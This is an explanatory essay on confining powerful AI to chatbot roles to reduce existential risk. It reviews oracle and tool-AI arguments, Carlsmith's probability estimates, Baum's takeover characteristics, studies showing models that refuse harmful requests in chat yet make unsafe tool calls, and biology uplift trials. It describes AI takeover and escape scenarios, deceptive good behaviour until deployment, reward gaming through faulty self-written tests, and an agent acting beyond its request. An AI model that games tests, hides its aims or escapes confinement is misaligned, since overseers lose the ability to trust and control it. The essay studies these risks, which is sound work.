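# Keeping powerful AI in chatbot roles to reduce existential risk, and the limits of doing so

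## What does it mean to keep a powerful AI in a chatbot role?

Keeping a powerful AI in a chatbot role means letting it answer questions and do nothing else. People read the answers and decide whether to act on them. The idea comes up in debates about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It is appealing because a system that cannot spend money or run software has few direct ways to do damage, however capable it is. A stricter version would keep the most capable systems out of use altogether.

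A programmer might ask a chatbot why a web page has a scrollbar that shouldn't be there. The chatbot would receive a screenshot and perhaps some pasted code, and would reply with a likely cause and a suggested change. The programmer would then open the files, make the change, reload the page and, if the scrollbar was still there, ask another question.

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving this problem to an agent instead. He gave a screenshot to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and asked it to look for the cause in the outside code his program relies on. When he came back a few minutes later, he saw his machine open a Firefox window and navigate to the faulty dialog box. He had not told the agent to use a browser, and he was fairly sure it had no way to operate one. The agent then opened a test page in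 Safari and ran a script to find that window among the others on his screen. On the face of it, Willison had only asked a question, and a chatbot given much the same words would have replied with a few paragraphs of advice.

Chatbots and agents can both be built on a language model, a program that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to respond usefully to requests. By itself, the model produces text. In a chatbot role, the text goes to a person, who takes any action. An agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through software or machines without a person carrying out each step. It does this through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A system's affordances are the means of action it has, such as web access or the ability to run code, spend money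 or control a machine.

The results an AI gets back from its commands matter as much as the commands themselves. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of an agent that books a summer holiday. If the best flight is full, the agent has to detect this and try another airline. A chatbot can recommend the flight, but it gets no sign that the flight is full unless the traveller tells it.

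### From unreleased to autonomous

Developers have more than two settings to choose from. Roughly from the tightest to the loosest, they are:

1. Unreleased. The developer has trained the model, and nobody outside the company can use it.
2. Released to selected users. The developer chooses which people or organisations get access.
3. Text answers only. The public can converse with the model, which has no affordances.
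4. Answers with web search. The model can send queries and read pages before it replies.
5. Actions approved one by one. The model proposes a step, and the scaffold waits for a person to agree.
6. Autonomous action. The scaffold carries out whatever the model writes, and a person looks at the outcome afterwards, if at all.

The order is only rough, because who may use a model and what the model may do are separate choices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Such an arrangement does not by itself limit the approved organisations to conversation, so a model with few users may still have wide freedom to act.

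A model can also move along the range quickly. Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version with added safeguards less than three months later.

Web search falls between a chatbot and an agent. Most people would still call a system that looks things up a chatbot, but a search query is a small action, since it leaves the developer's computers and reaches someone else's. Scientific American counts the use of search engines among the innovations that have made AI tools more agentic. Systems that need a person's approval for each step are also hard to classify. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has a section for people who approve steps as the agent works,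 so this is an ordinary way to run a current model. How much approval restricts the model depends on how closely the person reads, and someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon is running something close to an autonomous agent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects people to check less the more they use and trust a system, which seems right.

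In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) places the start of deployment on this range at the point where a system leaves development and testing and begins to influence the real world, even if only through people who do what it tells them. By that definition, a text-only chatbot is already deployed. It affects the world when a patient changes a dose on its advice or an engineer pastes its code into a control system. Carlsmith adds that deployment is often gradual. His example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI released to some people before others, through an interface the company still controlled.

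Showing that an AI is harmless before deployment does not show that a chatbot is harmless, because a chatbot has already been deployed. The chatbot role closes off many of the routes by which a model's output can affect the world, but the output can still have effects through the people who read it, and there may be millions of them.

### Three different proposals

Wanting a powerful AI to "stay a chatbot" may mean supporting any of three proposals, and people often use arguments for one to support another.

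The simplest approach is to withhold the most capable systems from release and accept the loss of whatever good they might have done. But a model withheld from the public can still have real effects if its developer uses it internally. According to Anthropic, before Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were on sale, they had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

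A more permissive proposal is to release capable systems for conversation only. Carlsmith would class this as controlling a system's options, meaning what its circumstances would allow it to do if it tried. He compares controlling options to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work but does not give him access to the company bank account, so Bob's motives need not matter much. His abilities still matter, because if he were a better hacker, he might get into the account anyway, and the employer might never know. Similarly, restricting an AI to conversation does not require it to have good objectives, but the restriction must hold against whatever the AI is able to do.

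The most ambitious proposal is to build systems that lack goals of their own, which would change the AI itself and not just its surroundings. The word "agent" causes confusion here because researchers have long used it very broadly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the field has viewed all systems as agents for decades: "It's just that some of them are very simple." Carlsmith uses a narrower concept, agentic planning, in which a system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and then carries out the plan. He says that a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

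Suppose a user asks a language model for an excellent business plan. The model is a planner in Carlsmith's sense if it chooses what to put in the plan because of what the user will then do, and because that outcome serves an objective of its own. If it just produces the sort of text that the request calls for, it isn't a planner in this sense, even though it has written a plan. Both models are in a chatbot role, and a reader might find their answers identical.

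The proposals can succeed or fail separately. A company can restrict a system to conversation even if the system has objectives nobody intended, and a system without any objectives can still help a malicious user. Evidence that a chatbot cannot reach the internet doesn't show what objectives it has, if any.

### Oracles, tools and ChatGPT

Both of the proposals that allow some use are older than the chatbots they now seem to describe. The phrase "oracle AI" was in use by May 2011. The fullest early treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It starts from the concern that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected, so the paper considers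 oracles as a narrower case that might be more manageable. It reviews various methods of controlling an oracle, including incentives, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a powerful AI had to pursue a goal at all while he was assessing the Singularity Institute. The institute, a small research group, expected a future AI to pursue a goal with overwhelming power, so it wanted to work out how to give the AI a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate what would follow from different actions, its designers can have it report the result and leave the acting to others. He compared this to Google Maps,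 which displays a route to the user's chosen destination and lets the user add constraints or ask for another route, but does not drive the car.

He sketched the program in a few lines of code. It takes a fixed body of data *D* and runs through the possible actions. For each action *a* it predicts an outcome, *f*(*a*, *D*), and scores that outcome by a measure *P*, which it has built from the user's request. It keeps the action with the best score:

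$$A = \arg\max_{a} P(f(a, D))$$

The last line of the program then reports *A* to the user. A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that a tool and an agent differ only in that last line. Both calculate which action would do best. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely side effects and the other options that scored well, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose the tool version whenever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software.

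He distinguished his tool from an oracle. The oracles he had read about were agents "trapped in a box", with goals that people had to hold in check, or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no wants, so people would not need to contain it and it would not try to mislead them, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He said he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program itself. Tallinn's main reply was that the separation would not last, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that kept asking the tool for the best next action and carried it out. Karnofsky granted that this would probably be easy. That leaves him with the fairly narrow claim that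 a true tool removes the danger of a system working against its own user, for as long as people leave it a tool.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model with a plain chat interface, and answering questions became the form in which most of the public met AI. It looked a good deal like Karnofsky's picture, since the user asked a question, read the reply and decided what to do. It also kept the separation he relied on, because a model's text does nothing until a person acts on it or a scaffold runs it. But a chatbot gives only a reply, without listing its candidate actions and their scores, and the reply comes from a network whose workings its developers understand poorly. Carlsmith had noted that a system like GPT-3 could be doing something like agentic planning as it generated text, and that the text might not reveal this. OpenAI's product design limited ChatGPT to conversation,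 but that did not settle whether a model like it has anything resembling goals.

By late 2026 the leading models do much of their work as agents. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported at the September launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the model operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does and produces finished documents and presentations. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for a user's hardest projects. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In testing before their November release, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and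 took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Some agents now start work without waiting for a request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains to developers how to build one that is idle most of the time and starts when a timer runs out or a message arrives from other software. The agent works without direct supervision, saves a record of what happened and goes idle again, repeating this cycle indefinitely.

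## Why would keeping powerful AI out of wider use remove most catastrophic risk?

To take control of the world from people, an AI would need great ability, goals that conflict with theirs, and a way to influence events. Without a way to influence events, it can do little harm. Even an excellent strategist with terrible goals can't carry out its plans if nobody runs its code or follows its advice.

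This is a strong argument because, of the conditions for catastrophe, developers have the most control over the channel through which a model can act. They can't look up a model's objectives or be confident that they set them correctly, but they write the scaffold that determines whether it can send an email or make a payment. Restricting the channel still helps if they are wrong about the model's motives, because people have a chance to notice bad answers before acting on them.

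### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith put numbers on the danger, which makes it possible to estimate how much restraint might achieve. He considers AI systems that combine agentic planning with two other properties: they outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would lead to. He argues in six steps that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

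1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
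5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The total is about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warns readers not to rely on the numbers. The total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he used low and high guesses for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. The premise-by-premise figures also predate ChatGPT. Someone who thinks the first two premises are settled because companies now sell capable agents would multiply only the remaining four and get just under 10 per cent.

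Keeping powerful AI in chatbot roles acts most directly on the fourth premise, which is about deployed systems. If it cut that premise's probability to a tenth, from 65 to 6.5 per cent, the total risk would also fall to a tenth, from 5.1 to 0.5 per cent, even if nobody improved any AI's objectives.

The total falls in proportion only if the other five probabilities stay the same, and the fifth might not. The fifth is the probability of full disempowerment, given that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. If AIs restricted to conversation still do that much damage, they are probably unusually capable, or the restriction has broken down. Either would make full disempowerment more likely. If the fifth probability doubled to 80 per cent, the total would be 1.0 per cent, and restraint would have removed four-fifths of the risk. A restriction that slowed the AI down and gave people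 time to respond would instead lower the fifth probability.

Restraint also has to be close to universal, because the fourth premise is true if *some* deployed systems seek power. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of deploying a system that does the damage, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, which matches Carlsmith's figure. If five of the developers stop, the chance falls only to 41 per cent. If nine stop, it is still 10 per cent, more than the 6.5 per cent in the earlier example.

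Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for risks outside the six premises. His examples include a system that gets out without anyone choosing to deploy it, and a system that seeks power although it lacks one of the three properties. If these risks add 1.5 points and restraint doesn't reduce them, restraint still cuts the total by about 70 per cent, from 6.6 to 2.0 per cent. Carlsmith doesn't count catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

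The tenth is only an illustration. It may be too high for a model that nobody outside the developer can use, and too low for a public chatbot, which already counts as deployed under Carlsmith's definition.

He also gives a reason to expect restraint. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. A technology that nobody can make safe does little harm if people leave it alone, though they also lose its benefits.

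The comparison is weaker for AI in two ways. First, plane crashes are obvious, but an AI with bad objectives may behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it. Carlsmith worries most about systems that look good enough to deploy. Second, a reckless airline mainly endangers its own passengers, while a reckless AI developer could endanger everyone, including people who chose not to use its AI.

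### What a takeover would require

Carlsmith was writing about future systems. By 2024 there were real ones to assess, and Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared them with seven characteristics that earlier theorists had linked to an AI takeover. He wrote the risk as

$$R = P_T(C_1, \ldots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on six capabilities, and $P_K$ is the probability that catastrophe follows if it is able to, which depends on its goals. The last column below applies his list to a model that can only converse.

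| Characteristic | Baum's verdict on the models of 2024 | Effect of a chat-only role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence amplification: raising its own abilities, for instance with more computing power or copies of itself | Confined to narrow areas | Blocks direct attempts; researchers can still use its answers to build a better model |
| 2. Strategizing: planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition | Poor | Leaves the planning, but people must carry out the plan |
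| 3. Social manipulation | Substantial promise, with errors | Blocks very little |
| 4. Hacking | Useful to human hackers, far from autonomous | Blocks direct attacks; a person can still run its code |
| 5. Technology research | Useful to human scientists, far from autonomous | Blocks running experiments; leaves the ideas |
| 6. Economic productivity | Promising, but unreliable | Blocks earning and spending; users can still profit from its advice |
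| 7. Dangerous goals | Uncertain | None |

A chat-only role therefore blocks the autonomous form of four of the six capabilities. It leaves strategizing and social manipulation mostly intact, and Baum suggests these two may be especially important because they recur across the earlier literature. He gives no exact form for $P_T$ and notes that the capabilities interact, as when an AI manipulates someone into revealing a password. So blocking four of the six could cut the probability by much more or much less than two-thirds.

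The benefit is clearer for his gradual takeover scenarios than for his rapid ones. In a gradual takeover, people hand more and more of the economy, including the computers that run industry and infrastructure, to interconnected AI systems until they can't remove the automation without disaster. A chat-only rule would stop this near the start because people would still be operating the machinery. In a rapid takeover, a single system gains enormous ability and overpowers everyone else, so the rule would have to contain a much more capable system.

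Baum concluded that the models of 2024 had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over, mainly because they planned badly. In one of his examples, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, and one of its attempts read "Survive to both need we" when reversed.

That verdict is now out of date. Anthropic's latest models produced the 30-hour proof conversion and the electronic devices, and OpenAI's latest models do professional work. These are clear signs of planning, technology research and economic productivity, though none involves outwitting opponents over months or years. Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos until it had better safeguards, which suggests that the company takes the model's hacking ability seriously.

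Intelligence amplification is harder to judge. Baum said he would worry much more if existing models were doing most of the cutting-edge work in language model development. Helping Anthropic's engineers with software migrations is only a step in that direction. He recommended watching for growth in these capabilities as a warning sign that might justify stronger measures, and by that standard there have been several warning signs. As $P_T$ rises, safety depends more on the models' goals and on the limits people place on their actions.

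### Could AI without long-term goals do most of the work?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman offer a reason to think that one kind of restraint on AI would mean giving up little, which would make it easier to accept. Writing in the GPT-3 period, they divide AI systems by how far ahead their goals are. An AI with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. An AI with a long-term goal pursues a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until its results are in, such as maximising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world.

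They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they say humanity would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the *only* powerful ones in several key domains. Otherwise a hostile AI would face people who have excellent short-term AI of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

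Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic. Better models improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but far enough ahead even the best models do no better than a simple rule of thumb. They think strategy is similar. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2. They argue that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is suggestive at best, since comparisons among humans are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

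They also argue that long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is $(1-p)^H$. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, that is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. So they expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and they see no reason for a long-term goal to emerge unless it helps with those tasks. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score, and collect easy rewards later. But if its training rewarded each task separately, they say, it would have no reason to accept the low score.

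The essay's observation that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, had worked mainly in games is out of date. Developers now use it routinely on language models. The essay's broader claim has held up better. Thirty hours of work on a mathematical proof is still a short-term task by its definition, because a computer can check the result. Agents that run indefinitely are harder to reconcile with that claim. A reader commenting on the essay objected that a hostile AI needs only one area in which long-range plans bring a large advantage. That seems right, and the essay's general argument about diminishing returns can't rule it out.

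Barak and Edelman's short-term AI explicitly includes systems that drive cars and execute trades, so they are not defending the chatbot role. If they are right, a chat-only rule is stricter than it needs to be, and the systems to hold back are long-range autonomous strategists, which society could give up without losing much. But if they are wrong about which goals emerge from training, an AI that its developers think of as short-term could still have long-term goals. They acknowledge this possibility in a footnote and expect avoiding it to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

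### The same model in chat and as an agent

If confinement to conversation makes a model safer, the same model should do more harm when it has tools. Researchers have tested part of this. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a plain chat version, a version with tools such as one for wiring money or changing a student's grade, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the requests were harmful. A fixed set of 20 rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it skipped a required authorisation. The main measure was

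$$\Delta = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{harmful requests refused in chat}}$$

The results without the added pressure were:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

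So Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call in about half of the cases it had refused in conversation. Adding safety reminders to the instructions helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, the reminders cut $\Delta$ from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, but only from 25 to 23 per cent for Mistral.

The measure is one-sided because it covers only the requests that a model refused in chat. Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11 per cent of them when it had tools, partly because it seldom used the tools. Every call it did make on a harmful request was unsafe. Mistral and Gemma also failed to refuse in chat more often than they made unsafe calls. This does not show that the chatbots were more dangerous, since a bad answer and a bad action are not equally harmful, but it does mean that $\Delta$ doesn't measure the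 overall difference in safety. The tool versions of the requests were also worded differently and named specific tools, which may account for some of the gap.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. They kept the requests unchanged and altered the surrounding instructions in stages. Telling a model to behave like an agent, without giving it tools, made no consistent difference to its refusal rate. Showing it the tools but asking it to reply in conversation lowered the refusal rate in every model, by 6 to 39 percentage points in the milder of two versions. When the instructions also told the model to use the tools, the rate was 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in plain conversation. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B,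 which refused 94 per cent of the requests in conversation and 10 per cent with tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, so the models had not simply failed to recognise the harm. But when a model had tools, the signal had to be much stronger before it refused. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by restoring the internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping it from using tools rather than by making it use them safely.

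Both studies support the case for the chatbot role and give developers a reason not to rely on conversational tests before giving a model tools. But they are weak evidence about catastrophe. The models are small by current standards, although Rodríguez and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2025) and Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a similar gap in frontier models. More importantly, the experiments test whether a model obeys a user who asks for something harmful, while Carlsmith's fourth premise is about a model that seeks power without being asked. Refusal rates are little evidence about that, and these results give no reason to prefer an estimate of a tenth over a half or a hundredth.

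### Would a capable AI seek power at all?

Confinement matters less if AI systems are unlikely to seek power. The usual reason to expect them to seek it is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as money, survival and influence, because these are useful for almost any final goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea are far too weak to support the case for catastrophe.

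He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the fact that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He calls this last and strongest claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

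One argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk starts from the difficulty of giving it exactly the right goals. Thorstad accepts that there will be errors, but thinks some would be harmless. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Stuart Russell has imagined a more dangerous error, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. But he tested the model only in conversation, and the tool experiments give some reason to doubt that a model would refuse to carry out the same plans it rejects in a chat.

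There is also a mathematical argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a certain kind of model, agents tend to prefer choices that keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Each room leads to several further states, while shutdown leads only to more shutdown. If we assign a reward to every state and shuffle the rewards in all the permitted ways, at least as many shuffles favour entering a room as favour shutting down. In this sense, "most" goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

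Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. So either there is an easy way to make AI harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do. He also thinks the shuffling of values is misleading. It is mathematically possible for someone who helps an old lady across the road to have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened, because neither upbringing nor training works by shuffling values.

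Thorstad concludes that the case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is unproven, not that the claim is false. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and proves that on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to prefer more power. But many real options can't be ranked this way. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to make a few rare outcomes more likely, so predicting which option an agent would choose requires knowing its goals.

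The prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful whatever the agent wants. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents have rivals and seizing power is risky.

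Tarsney doesn't discuss confinement, but his result suggests it has two opposing effects. Keeping an AI in a chatbot role puts near-absolute power further out of reach, which should make trying to seize it less tempting. It also leaves the AI with very little influence, and Tarsney notes that an agent in that position may accept large sacrifices or risks for a chance at absolute power. A confined AI with strong goals of its own would have little to lose. Which effect is larger depends on how likely an escape is to succeed, so a weak restriction could be worse than it looks.

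For someone persuaded by Thorstad, confinement is worth less because there is less risk to remove. His objections bear on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. If a sceptic lowered the third from 40 to 10 per cent and the fourth from 65 to 20 per cent, the total risk would be about 0.4 per cent before any confinement. Cutting the fourth premise to a tenth of its new value would still remove nine-tenths of the risk, but that is about 0.36 of a percentage point, compared with 4.6 points on the original figures. Society would give up just as many useful agents in either case.

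## What harm can an AI do if it can only talk?

A chatbot can affect the world only through the people who read its output, but there are many of them. By late 2025, over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, just one of its uses, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models.

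A chatbot could help users who want to do harm but lack the skill. It might also talk well-meaning users into doing something harmful, or give them instructions whose real effect they can't see. Helping a malicious user doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, so that risk remains even if Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking are right.

### Help for people who want to do harm

Biological weapons get the most attention because an infection can keep spreading without further effort from whoever released it. Researchers measure the danger as uplift, which is how much more successful people with AI help are at a task than people without it.

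By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. But nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do anything new at a laboratory bench.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Of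 the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were some signs that AI helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group got through than of the other group. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though that estimate was also compatible with no gain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's opinion of their chatbots fell, while the other group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

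One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and that text conveys badly. If it were the only explanation, it would be a lasting barrier to harm through conversation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause, which was that the chatbots had often given bad advice. Participants could do one stage, choosing the right materials, entirely on a computer. The original count had 56 people in the AI group choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the practical work may have been as high as 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no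 longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is decent evidence about the models of mid-2025 but rather poor evidence about their successors.

Uplift looks much larger when the task is on paper or on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds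 would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the rate.

Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. AISI had yet to publish most of that work when it wrote its report, so the findings are difficult to weigh against Hong and colleagues' trial. The novices' success also doesn't show that they succeeded because of the model.

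Trials with beginners may understate how much chatbots can help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, with the safeguards removed, in a trial with PhD biologists who had no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding procedure from the published literature, and graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

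In the same trial, Anthropic also had the model write the protocol by itself, as an agent, and it averaged 4.0 errors over five runs. A person who consulted the model got a plan about as good. So for this sort of task, restricting the model to a chatbot role would do little to hinder a malicious user.

A table of human trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) suggests that the effect has grown as models have become more capable. Two 2024 trials in the table found no significant uplift, while a later one found an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tasks differ too much for these figures to form a trend, and some trials are too small to settle anything. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a hypothetical virus reconstruction with either Beam or a rival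 model. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial is weak support for this because, as the company acknowledged, the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and the result was not statistically significant.

In its September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it could not be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, but would assume as a precaution that it could. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon, because it had weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, and tended to make mistakes that only experts catch. The second judgement matters more for existential risk, because a pathogen that threatened human survival would presumably have to be new,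 but better models are likely to overturn that judgement.

Hacking is different because the whole attack takes place in software and needs no laboratory. A chatbot can write an attack program, but the user has to run it and report what happened. The controlled evidence mostly concerns systems that can run programs and read the results themselves. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), researchers recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. They paired participants by experience and gave one person in each pair a coding agent. This measures what an agent adds, and conversation alone would presumably add less. The agent failed to gain a foothold on any of the internal machines, so the human testers still had something to contribute.

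### When a person supplies the plan

Carlsmith's argument is about a single system that has great ability, makes plans and understands what power would bring. But a person could supply the planning and the understanding. Someone who wants to control a country could use a chatbot that is superb at engineering, hacking and propaganda but has no aims of its own. The person would decide what to ask for and when to act, and would hide the project from anyone who might stop it. If the plan worked, everyone else would lose control of their future just as thoroughly as if the AI had wanted power for itself.

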